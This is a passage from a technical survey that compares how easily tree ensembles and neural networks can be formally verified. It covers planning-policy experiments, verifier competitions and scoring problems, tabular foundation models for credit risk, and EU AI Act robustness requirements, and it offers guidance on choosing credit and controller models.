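Jain and colleagues made the most direct comparison by verifying tree ensembles and neural networks that control the same systems. Such a controller, called an action policy, scores each possible action in the current state and selects the one with the highest score. The policy must never lead from a permitted start state to an unsafe state before it reaches the goal. The verifier therefore has to consider long sequences of decisions, and there are usually too many states to check one at a time.

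Predicate abstraction deals with this by grouping states by a few yes-or-no conditions. For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor with positions 0 to 9 and a wall at 10. Its policy moves it forward at positions 0 to 6 and 9, and keeps it still at 7 and 8. It starts at position 5 or lower.

If the only condition is "the robot has hit the wall", there are two groups of states, and the policy can lead from one to the other because it steps forward at 9. This is a false alarm, since the robot stops at 7 and never reaches 9. The verifier then adds a condition such as "the position is 8 or higher", which separates positions 0 to 7 from positions 8 and 9. No step leads from the lower group to the higher one, so the robot is safe.

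For each pair of groups and each action, the verifier must check whether the policy ever chooses that action in a state where it leads from one group to the other. Jain and colleagues used Veritas to answer these queries for tree ensembles. For networks, the method uses Marabou, a logic solver designed for neural networks.

### Conditions written as extra trees

The multiclass version of Veritas accepts only boxes as input sets, but the queries contain conditions such as y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues express each condition as extra trees, one for every pair of values that breaks it. Each tree subtracts a large penalty from the score of the action in question when the input contains that pair. If every action's total lies between −5 and 5, a penalty of 10 leaves that action with at most −5, so it can never score higher than another action. When x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9, 93 of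 the 100 pairs break the condition y − x = 3, so it requires 93 extra trees.

With real-valued variables, infinitely many pairs of values break the condition, but the ensemble's output depends only on which interval between thresholds each value falls in. Suppose y must equal x + 1 and the trees split x at 1.3 and y at 2.4. If x is below 1.3, y must be below 2.3, so a single tree can penalize the whole box where x is below 1.3 and y is at least 2.4. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, so this method works for a condition that links two or three variables, but not for a budget shared by 20 features of a loan file.

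Conditions joined by "or" need another step. Ten conditions with three alternatives each would require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 queries. Jain and colleagues instead add an input for each alternative to indicate whether it holds, and penalize any state in which a condition has no true alternative. They use similar penalties to stop a policy from choosing actions that are impossible in the current state.

### What the comparison found

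The tasks were stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck, steering a robot around obstacles, and solving an Airbus logistics problem called Beluga. In Beluga, aircraft parts arrive in one order and the factory needs them in another, so the policy has to store some on racks. A state is unsafe if every rack is full.

For all tasks except the robot, Jain and colleagues ran each neural policy from 5,000 random start states and trained boosted ensembles and random forests to imitate its scores. The ensembles had 5 to 30 trees with depths of 4 to 15. They selected the ensembles that earned the highest reward from 10,000 other start states, leaving out any that had reached an unsafe state in simulation. Each verification run was limited to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

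The selected trees nearly always chose the same action as their neural teachers and reached the goal about as often, although good policies were sometimes hard to learn on Beluga. Verification was faster for the trees, often by orders of magnitude, in every case except a boosted ensemble for package delivery that could choose impossible actions. Some tree policies took seconds to prove safe, while verification of their neural teachers had reached no result after 12 hours.

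This experiment matches the task, the requirement, the time limits and, in most cases, the quality of the policies. Still, the gap could partly reflect the solvers, because Veritas may be a better tool than Marabou. Jain and colleagues also tried nuXmv, a general verification program not designed for machine-learning models. It verified a number of tree policies, but with neural policies it succeeded only in finding unsafe paths in package delivery. This suggests that the trees themselves are easier to analyze, at least on the tasks with whole-number variables. On the robot task, nuXmv failed with both kinds of model.

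The choice of Veritas also mattered, because it was at least ten times faster than the SMT solver Z3 and the integer-programming solver Gurobi except on the smallest block-stacking tasks, where Gurobi was about as fast. Devos and colleagues had also found Veritas faster than integer programming on most of their datasets.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about loan models. It ran on CPUs, and Jain and colleagues tested neither GPU-based verifiers such as α,β-CROWN nor networks trained for certification. Some of them had also developed Veritas. The trees learned from networks that had already solved the task, so the results don't show that trees could have learned equally good policies without those networks.

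A proof about a tree policy also doesn't cover the neural policy it imitates. One neural policy for the robot could drive it into a wall, but the trees that copied this policy were safe because they happened to turn at the last step. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues have since taken up the problem of repairing unsafe tree policies.

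### Faster checks with decision diagrams

In the 2026 paper *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller check the same tree policies without predicate abstraction. They write each state as a string of bits and represent sets of states as binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram branches on the values of individual bits and stores identical parts only once, so it can describe an enormous set compactly.

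The search begins with all start states and repeatedly computes which states the policy can reach next. It stops when it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states. Translating a large ensemble into diagrams for every possible state can take much longer than the search, so the best version translates only the part that applies to the states it has just reached.

Schubert and Höller tested 30 tree policies with limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes. They ran the method with Veritas again for comparison:

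| Task | Ensemble | Trees × depth | With Veritas | With diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | boosted | 20 × 4 | 4 s | 2 s |
| 6 blocks | boosted | 20 × 8 | 3,153 s | 138 s |
| 6 blocks | forest | 10 × 10 | 2,118 s | 12 s |
| 8 blocks, cost not an input | boosted | 30 × 8 | 12,140 s | 1,459 s |
| 8 blocks, cost an input | boosted | 20 × 8 | unsolved | unsolved |
| Package delivery | boosted | 10 × 4 | 1,075 s | 2 s |
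| Package delivery | forest | 20 × 15 | unsolved | unsolved |
| Beluga | forest | 20 × 6 | 26 s | 4 s |

The method using Veritas solved 26 of the 30 cases, including 22 in under a minute. The best version using diagrams solved 27, including 25 in under a minute. Other versions solved two more, including the package-delivery forest, but one policy remains undecided.

These results show that verification of tree policies has improved since 2024. Schubert and Höller tested no neural policies, however, so their results can't be used to measure how far trees are now ahead of networks. Their method also requires integer variables, so it doesn't apply to the robot's continuous sensor readings.

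### Networks built from logical formulas

Formula neural networks are another alternative to ordinary networks, besides trees. Their hidden units compute "and" or "or" over yes-or-no inputs. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural policies on 26 related tasks and gave each verification run 24 hours and 16 gigabytes.

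The verifier settled only 5 of the 26 ordinary networks, but it settled 12 formula networks trained to choose the same action as the teacher and 16 trained to reproduce the teacher's scores. In the most extreme case, verification time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43 seconds for a policy that the verifier proved safe. Discrete structure can therefore make a network easier to verify too.

The results for ordinary networks, where 5 of 26 were solved, are not directly comparable with the 26 of 30 tree policies that the Veritas method solved, because the tasks only partly overlap and the time limits and computers differed. Verification timed out on the other 21 networks, but Putrich and colleagues found an unsafe run for 18 of them by simulating the policy. Reporting only the verifier's timeouts would count these 18 as hard cases, although ordinary testing settles them.

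Easier verification sometimes came with a worse policy. Most of the formula networks on which the verifier reached a verdict were unsafe. The verifier proved formula networks trained on scores safe more often than those trained on actions, but on some tasks the score-trained networks reached the goal much less often than their teachers.

### How network verifiers compete

Researchers who verify neural networks compare their tools at VNN-COMP, a competition that grew out of a 2019 workshop and has run every year since 2020. Teams receive networks in the ONNX format and requirements in the VNN-LIB format, so every tool can run on the same files.

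Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 each team could choose one of three equally priced machines, one with 64 virtual processor cores and two with fewer cores and a GPU. The time limits for the cases in a benchmark could total at most six hours. Tools earned no extra points for finishing before the time limit. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, so a benchmark with 12 cases counted as much as one with 1,080.

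Participants voted on the benchmarks. Sixteen had the support of at least half of the teams and formed the regular track, and the other nine formed an extended track. Seven tools took part. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of about 2,700 cases, followed by NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on benchmarks from both tracks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
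|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence safety | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| Vision Transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
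| VGG-16 image network | 138 million | 150,000 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Verifiers decided every case for the largest network but left 75 undecided for Transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Some requirements for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change, which keeps the search small. The Transformer benchmark leaves out cases that an attack or a simple bound can settle, so its failure rate doesn't show how often verification would fail on ordinary images.

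The sentence-safety networks are the closest in size to a small loan model. They have 30 numerical inputs and one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases within the limit of 20 seconds each. The inputs are summaries of sentences, not incomes and debts, but the result shows that a network of this size can be practical to verify.

The competition has its own biases. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose at least seven of the 25 benchmarks. Teams can also tune their tools to each benchmark, although they must fix their settings before the organizers release the final test cases. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced similar procedures for the following year, with a month between the benchmark vote and the tool deadline. Ladner and colleagues report that the organizers of the 2026 edition ran every tool themselves on rented cloud machines,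 with settings the tools' authors provided.

### When the tools disagree

Rounding errors complicated the scoring in 2025. Some counterexamples broke the requirement on one machine but not on another. The organizers therefore calculated two sets of scores. Strict scoring accepts a counterexample only if it breaks the requirement when they rerun it, and the alternative allows an error of 0.000001. This small tolerance changed some results completely:

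| Benchmark | Tool | Strict scoring | With tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 classes | NNV | 190 proofs, first place | 171 proofs, 19 wrong answers, last place |
| SoundnessBench | NeuralSAT | 12 proofs | 12 wrong answers |
| SoundnessBench | CORA | 18 proofs | 18 wrong answers |
| Sentence safety | SobolBox | 795 proofs, 21 wrong answers | 413 proofs, 403 wrong answers |

SoundnessBench tests whether verifiers make mistakes. All 50 of its requirements are false, and the counterexamples are deliberately hard to find. Even so, NeuralSAT and CORA received credit for a total of 30 proofs under strict scoring. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples.

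SobolBox samples inputs and reports a proof when it finds no violation, so it is not a sound verifier. Under strict scoring, it still settled more of the sentence-safety cases than four of the other six tools. A comparison based only on speed and the number of answers could therefore rank an unsound tool above a sound one.

### No shared test for tree verifiers

No similar competition for tree verifiers appears to exist. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) even describes a separate contest for neural networks that control physical systems. The closest equivalent for trees is the set of policies from Jain and colleagues, which Schubert and Höller reused. Its tasks are written in the JANI modeling language, and its ensembles are in Veritas's own format. ONNX can also represent tree ensembles, so the lack of a model format is not the main obstacle.

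Without a competition, developers choose the models, time limits and rival tools for their own experiments. Merging, for example, did much better on HIGGS in its developers' experiments than in the Leuven group's, which used ensembles the group had trained itself. The 800-tree figure for SViM also comes from models its developers selected. Calling a tree verifier state of the art therefore means only that it beat the tools its developers tested, on the models they used.

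No one systematically penalizes wrong answers, either. Devos and colleagues showed that checking classes in pairs can give wrong results when a model has more than two classes. A shared benchmark with a few small forests and known answers could have exposed this problem earlier.

### How large the advantage is

The best evidence that tree ensembles have an advantage comes from planning tasks, where ensembles of up to 30 trees were often tens or hundreds of times faster to verify than the small networks they imitated. These results support Jain and colleagues' narrower hypothesis that trees often balance quality and verifiability better than networks do on problems small enough to verify fully.

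The advantage of trees is less clear for aircraft collision avoidance. VoTE checked most of its tree ensembles in about a second each, but the slowest took ten minutes. In the 2025 competition, three network verifiers settled all 186 cases within the 116-second limit per case. The hardware and some of the requirements differed, so these times don't show which kind of model is easier to check. Some of the first checks of these networks took days, so comparing trees with those times would greatly overstate their advantage today.

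For lending and similar decisions on tabular data, nobody appears to have published a comparison that meets the conditions above. The size of any advantage there is unknown, both for checks on single applicants and for requirements on all possible inputs. A benchmark that could measure it would include:

- Several public tabular datasets, with both numerical and categorical features, and fixed training, validation and test sets.
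- Boosted trees, random forests and networks at several matched levels of accuracy, including versions of each that someone has trained to be easy to verify. Each version needs several training runs, because models of the same size can take very different times to check.
- Identical requirements in original units, with rules for valid categories and dependent features. They should cover local robustness, sensitivity to protected features and monotonicity.
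- Some cases with planted counterexamples and others with independently checked proofs, so that the organizers can detect wrong answers in both directions.
- Machines of equal cost, a common time limit, and separate counts of proofs, counterexamples, wrong answers and undecided cases. The total time should include timeouts and any extra training or pruning that made the model easier to check.
- Organizers who have not developed any of the competing tools, and who rerun every counterexample in the program that would make the actual decisions.

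## Whether verifiability justifies choosing trees for high-stakes decisions

Nobody has measured the advantage of trees on loan data under fair conditions, but lenders and manufacturers have to choose models anyway. The argument for choosing a tree ensemble because a verifier can check it has five premises:

1. A tree ensemble is easier to verify than an equally accurate network.
2. The properties that a verifier can prove matter to the people affected.
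3. Choosing trees costs little accuracy.
4. Someone runs the verifier and acts on what it finds.
5. No other option does better.

The argument depends on all five. For example, a bank that never runs the verifier gains nothing from a model that is easy to verify, though it may still prefer trees because they take little compute to train.

### Easier proofs at equal accuracy

The planning experiments by Jain and colleagues are the best support for this premise, because the trees nearly always made the same choices as the networks and were usually much faster to verify. A lender could object that it makes little difference whether a check takes a minute or an hour if both models can be verified overnight. Network verifiers have already settled every case in a competition benchmark of networks about the size of a small loan model.

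This objection holds for checks on single applicants but less well for requirements on all possible inputs. The sensitivity tool by Varshney and colleagues never timed out on two-class ensembles, whereas comparable proofs for neural networks have mostly involved small networks. The tools for trees are therefore better for questions about sex or age, although nobody has run both kinds of tool on matched loan models.

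The most accurate ensemble may also be hard to verify. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, usually trains each conventional model on eight overlapping parts of the data and averages the results. Its best scores for boosted trees also combine several settings. If each of the eight ensembles had 500 trees, a verifier would have to handle 4,000, far more than in most of the experiments described so far. A bank that reports the accuracy of the large model and the verification time of a small one has not shown that any single model is both that accurate and that quick to verify.

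### What a proof leaves out

A verifier can show that a typing error cannot reverse an applicant's decision, or that earning more never hurts. These are things an applicant would care about. But the applicant also wants the decision to be right, and a verifier cannot establish that from the model alone. Several kinds of error lie outside any such proof:

- **Wrong labels.** If the bank's payment system fails and the bank records the missed payment as a default, the model learns from the mistake.
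- **Missing outcomes.** A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepted, so the data contain no outcomes for the people it turned away.
- **A changed population.** Suppose prices rise by 20%, so that an income of 30 buys what 25 used to buy. The loan model still approves everyone with an income of 30 or more, and every certificate about it remains true. But the people at the threshold are now poorer than the borrowers in the training data.
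- **A badly chosen target.** A model that predicts repayment within a year does not predict whether the borrower can afford the loan.

Zhao and colleagues mention COMPAS, a system used in US courts that incorrectly predicted a higher risk of reoffending for African American offenders than for white defendants. To find such an error, someone has to compare predictions with what people later did. A verifier that only changes the race column could miss the error, because other columns may carry the same information.

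A model can violate a desirable-sounding property, such as robustness, without being wrong. Chandra and colleagues examined 258 robustness violations near test cases in one ensemble. For 35 of them, the training data also contained different labels within the same small distance, so a change in the prediction was expected. Another 137 were unexpected, and the remaining 86 could not be classified from the data. A bank that treated all 258 as faults would put some of its effort into removing distinctions that the model had learned correctly.

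The proofs are still useful because they rule out one kind of failure, even if others remain, provided that the bank does not present the certificate as proof that the model is safe. Verification can also show that a model is unfair. Zhao and colleagues note that most of the systems used as benchmarks in many fairness studies are unfair. Easy verification helps the bank discover such a problem sooner, but applicants benefit only if the bank then fixes it.

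Networks have an advantage if the bank uses the score to set an interest rate. A tree ensemble's score changes in jumps, so two nearly identical applicants can get quite different rates. Developers can limit a network's slope during training so that a small change in income always has a small effect on the rate.

The advantage is smaller for a yes-or-no decision, because a network's decision also has to switch between yes and no at some point. Monotone trees at least guarantee that an applicant with a higher income does no worse than an otherwise identical applicant.

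### How accurate trees are now

In 2022, Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree-based models still outperformed deep learning on typical tabular data. For a few years, a bank could therefore choose trees without giving up accuracy. But *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that some tuned networks, as well as foundation models on small datasets, matched or outperformed boosted trees.

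A tabular foundation model is a large network pretrained on many tables, most of them synthetic. The user supplies labeled rows and a new case, and the model predicts the new label without further training. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, says that such models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. The company's next report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), ranks the company's newest model first among 89 methods on the TabArena benchmark.

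That lead does not extend to every kind of data. In the same report, tuned conventional networks still did better on datasets with more than 100,000 rows, on predictions about later periods, and on grouped data (where the test cases come from a new source, such as another hospital). On smaller datasets, the new model matched the best alternatives for later periods and grouped data. *Beyond IID*, which predates this model, found that foundation models clearly won on half of its datasets and tied on another fifth, but lost to tuned trees and networks on large or grouped data. Several of its contributors work for Prior Labs, so they had little reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

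Medical results are mixed too. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost scored higher than TabPFN-3 on the intensive-care dataset MIMIC (0.819 versus 0.792) but lower on a diabetes dataset (0.828 versus 0.842).

The most relevant evidence for a lender comes from *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. It measured AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. TabPFN-3 came first with 0.764, and CatBoost was the best of the boosted-tree programs with 0.750. Out of 1,000 such pairs, TabPFN-3 would therefore order about 14 more correctly than CatBoost.

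The gap depends on how much the data can teach a model. Baesens and colleagues varied the number of loans and, separately, the share that defaulted:

| Loans in the experiment | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% defaulted | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% defaulted | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

The gap between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost was only 0.009 with 30,000 loans. When defaults were very rare, the gap was 0.035, and CatBoost did worse than logistic regression, which just adds up weighted features.

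A model can rank borrowers correctly and still misjudge their risk. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average. CatBoost overestimated it by 1.27 points on average, and logistic regression was almost exactly right. Lenders can correct such errors in a separate calibration step. Baesens and colleagues consider them less serious for approving loans than for calculating how much capital a bank needs.

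A small loss of accuracy still affects people. Suppose a bank switches to trees and gets 50 more decisions wrong out of 10,000, but verification leads it to correct 20 decisions it would otherwise have got wrong. The net result is 30 more wrong decisions. The bank may still accept this to rule out fraud or unequal treatment, but it should count the extra errors on its own data, at the cutoff it will use, because a difference in AUC does not provide that number.

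Trees are not a realistic substitute for networks on photographs, speech or free text, and they cannot replace a general-purpose system such as a chatbot. A bank can combine the two by using a network to turn text into numbers for the trees. *Beyond IID* does this with a language model that produces 32 numbers for each text field. A proof about the trees then covers changes to these numbers, but it does not show which changes in wording would produce them. For example, rewriting one sentence of a loan application could change all 32 numbers.

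### Verifying a model that reads its training data

A foundation model raises the question of what exactly the bank would verify. An ordinary model computes a score f(x) for an applicant x. A tabular foundation model computes f(x; D), where D contains the labeled rows that the bank supplies. If D stays fixed, this is still a function of x alone, and local robustness has its usual meaning:

f(x′; D) > 0 for every permitted version x′ of an approved applicant.

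TabPFN-3.5 can process D once and store the results, so a verifier could treat them as constants. But the network's size and structure make verification difficult. It has 220 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the small vision Transformers that are already hard for network verifiers to handle. It also averages eight predictions by default.

The proof is also harder because the model uses each number's rank among the training rows as well as its value. A rank changes in steps, so a tiny increase in income could abruptly change an input to the network when the income passes that of an earlier borrower. A limit on the network's slope would not by itself limit the effect of such a step.

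A certificate for f(x; D) also covers only one version of D. If the bank adds last month's loans, the score may change for every applicant. Retraining an ensemble would invalidate its certificates too, but adding rows to a table is so easy that a bank might do it every day without treating the result as a new model. Baesens and colleagues also warn that an outside supplier may change the model's weights or software. They recommend separate evidence about the pretrained system, the bank's data and preprocessing, and the combined application.

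The bank could ask for a stronger guarantee, that the decision stays the same even if some rows in D are wrong:

f(x′; D′) > 0 for every permitted x′ and every permitted version D′ of the data.

With 10,000 rows, there are 10,001 versions of D if at most one yes-or-no label is wrong, and about 50 million if at most two are. The same question is hard for trees, because each version could produce a different ensemble after training. The tree verifiers discussed so far do not address it. Trees do allow a proof about one fixed model, and no one appears to have published such a proof for a tabular foundation model of this size.

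### Whether anyone asks for a proof

The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy and robustness duties for high-risk systems, including those that score individuals' creditworthiness. These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for this group start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same dates and adds that the original date for high-risk systems was 2 August 2026.

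Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is, according to the European Commission's summary, *Article 15*. The developer should also take measures against attacks, including adversarial examples. The article does not require formal proof. A compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, also titled *Article 15*, lists documented error rates and robustness test reports as ways to show compliance.

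Technical standards could eventually be more specific. A company that follows a standard published under the Act is presumed to meet the corresponding duties. By October 2026, only one such standard was available for high-risk systems, and it concerned quality management. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, names the draft prEN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing accuracy and robustness. Until that standard is final, a bank cannot know how much weight an assessor will give to a certificate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, also identifies shortcomings in the legal provisions and a gap between their terms and those of machine-learning research.

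Baesens and colleagues describe bank supervisors as emphasizing how well a model ranks borrowers and how accurate its probabilities are, which banks show by comparing predictions with outcomes and monitoring the model over time. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model risk principles, in force since May 2024, call for independent validation but not formal proof.

Aviation comes closest to treating proofs as a normal kind of evidence, since guidelines for avionics software already describe how to use them. In a 2024 concept paper that offers non-binding guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that a trained model is stable and robust. EASA has also studied formal methods as one way to provide that evidence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the AI Act's deadlines, also amends the EU's regulations on civil aviation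 and machinery, so a manufacturer of controllers has to follow those as well.

Verifiability may have little practical value to a bank, because the bank can comply without proving anything. It should count as a reason for choosing trees only if the bank is willing to commit to using it. Before giving up any accuracy for the sake of proofs, the bank should write down which requirement it will check, who will run the verifier, how long each check may take, and what will happen to applicants whose decisions fail the check or remain undecided. A loan officer could review those cases. This would fit Recital 75 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), which gives mechanisms for safely interrupting a system as an example of a robustness measure.

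### Simpler models and other alternatives

Comparing only large ensembles and networks leaves out models that people can read. Cynthia Rudin argued for these in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She objects that explaining a complex model afterwards can misrepresent what the model does. She also argues that for tabular data with meaningful features, a model that people can understand directly is often about as accurate as a complex one.

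One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules for predicting arrest within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. A reader can see without a solver that the rules treat a 19-year-old man and a 19-year-old woman differently. The example also shows that a readable model can be unfair, so people still have to decide which differences are acceptable.

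Logistic regression is almost as easy to verify. Its score is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so if each feature i may change by up to εᵢ, the lowest possible score is

score(x) − (|w₁|ε₁ + |w₂|ε₂ + …).

Suppose a linear model gives an applicant a score of 2, with weights of 0.5 for income and −0.25 for debt, and income and debt may each change by up to 2 in either direction. The lowest possible score is 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is still positive, so these changes cannot reverse the approval. The sign of each weight also shows whether the score rises or falls as that feature increases.

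The accuracy lost to this simplicity varies. In the experiment by Baesens and colleagues with 15% defaults, logistic regression scored 0.054 lower than CatBoost, a large difference for a lender. With 750 loans, it scored only 0.004 lower. Other readable models can do better than logistic regression, and Baesens and colleagues cite several studies in which more flexible ones, including trees and additive models, lost little accuracy.

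An additive model has one curve for each feature and adds up their values. A boosted ensemble of one-split trees is an additive model because all the trees that test a given feature, such as income, combine into a single step curve. The bank can draw these curves, require them to rise or fall, and check L-infinity robustness exactly and very quickly. The model cannot represent interactions, such as debt mattering more when income is low, but this much more restricted ensemble may still be the strongest alternative to a large tree ensemble.

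Two other options keep more of a network's abilities. A small network with a limited slope suits decisions in which the score should change gradually. The bank can also train trees to imitate a stronger model. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) applies this approach to tabular foundation models and boosted trees. As with the planning policies, a proof would cover only the trees, so the bank would have to deploy the trees rather than the stronger model and measure how much accuracy the imitation lost.

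### Choosing a credit model

Suppose a bank has 30,000 past consumer loans and wants a model to approve or reject applications. The bank requires that a higher income never hurts an applicant and that an error of 5,000 euros in stated income does not reverse an approval. The model will not use sex as an input.

The bank should start with one-split boosted trees that are monotone in income. It can then train a monotone ensemble of perhaps 100 deeper trees to see whether interactions improve the predictions. Even if the bank never deploys a foundation model, comparing the trees with one indicates how much accuracy they give up. The bank should test all three on loans made after those in the training data, because, as *Beyond IID* explains, a random split can make a model look better than it will be on future cases.

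If the results resemble those of Baesens and colleagues, the foundation model's AUC will be about 0.01 higher. Giving up that difference is reasonable in exchange for a model that is monotone by construction and that a verifier can check for each new applicant. The bank should therefore choose trees, and use the deeper ensemble only if it is clearly more accurate than the one-split version and its checks still finish in time. If an approval fails the check for income errors, the bank can ask the applicant for a payslip, which removes the uncertainty about their income.

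The answer changes for a new product with a few hundred loans. Boosted trees and logistic regression then perform so similarly that the bank may as well use logistic regression, which is simpler. If defaults are also very rare, boosted trees could do worse than both logistic regression and a foundation model, so the bank would choose between those two. The foundation model would be more accurate, but the bank would have to rely on testing and human review instead of proofs.

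### Choosing a controller

Katz and colleagues verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks designed to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Network verifiers now settle every competition case about these networks, and the tree ensembles that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani trained for the same task were also mostly quick to check. Verifiers found violations in both the networks and the tree ensembles.

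Verifiability therefore gives an aircraft manufacturer no strong reason to replace these networks with trees. Both kinds of model are practical to check, and both need repair before anyone could rely on them. If the aircraft has enough memory, the manufacturer could also keep the original table, which avoids the errors that come from imitating it.

The manufacturer can also add a simple monitor that overrides the learned controller when two aircraft come too close. An engineer can write this monitor as a short program. The most important proof would then have to show that the monitor always acts early enough for the aircraft to avoid a collision. The learned controller could still give poor advice at other times, but it could not cause a collision that the monitor can prevent.

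The case for trees is stronger when a factory's policy chooses among a few actions, such as which part to move to which rack. Jain and colleagues found the largest advantage for trees on this kind of problem. Wherever they could verify both policies, the best tree policy was safe if its neural teacher was. On the Airbus logistics task, however, the trees sometimes performed worse than their teachers, so the factory's operators also have to compare how often each policy completes the work. Better inputs can make safe policies of both kinds easier to train, as the number of packages to the left of the truck did in the package-delivery task.

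For a machine whose commands vary continuously, such as a valve or a motor, a small neural network with a limited slope is usually the better choice. If a sensor reading fluctuates around a threshold, a tree ensemble can switch repeatedly between two quite different commands, which wears out the machine. The network changes its command only slightly.

Whichever model the manufacturer chooses, the proof also depends on how the manufacturer describes the machine. Jain and colleagues could not represent their robot's sensors exactly, so they allowed each movement a wider range of outcomes than it really has. A policy that is safe for all these outcomes is safe for the real robot, but an unsafe path found by the verifier may be a false alarm. An engineer has to confirm that the range covers the effects of worn brakes, slippery floors and delayed sensor readings, because the verifier does not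 check movements outside it.
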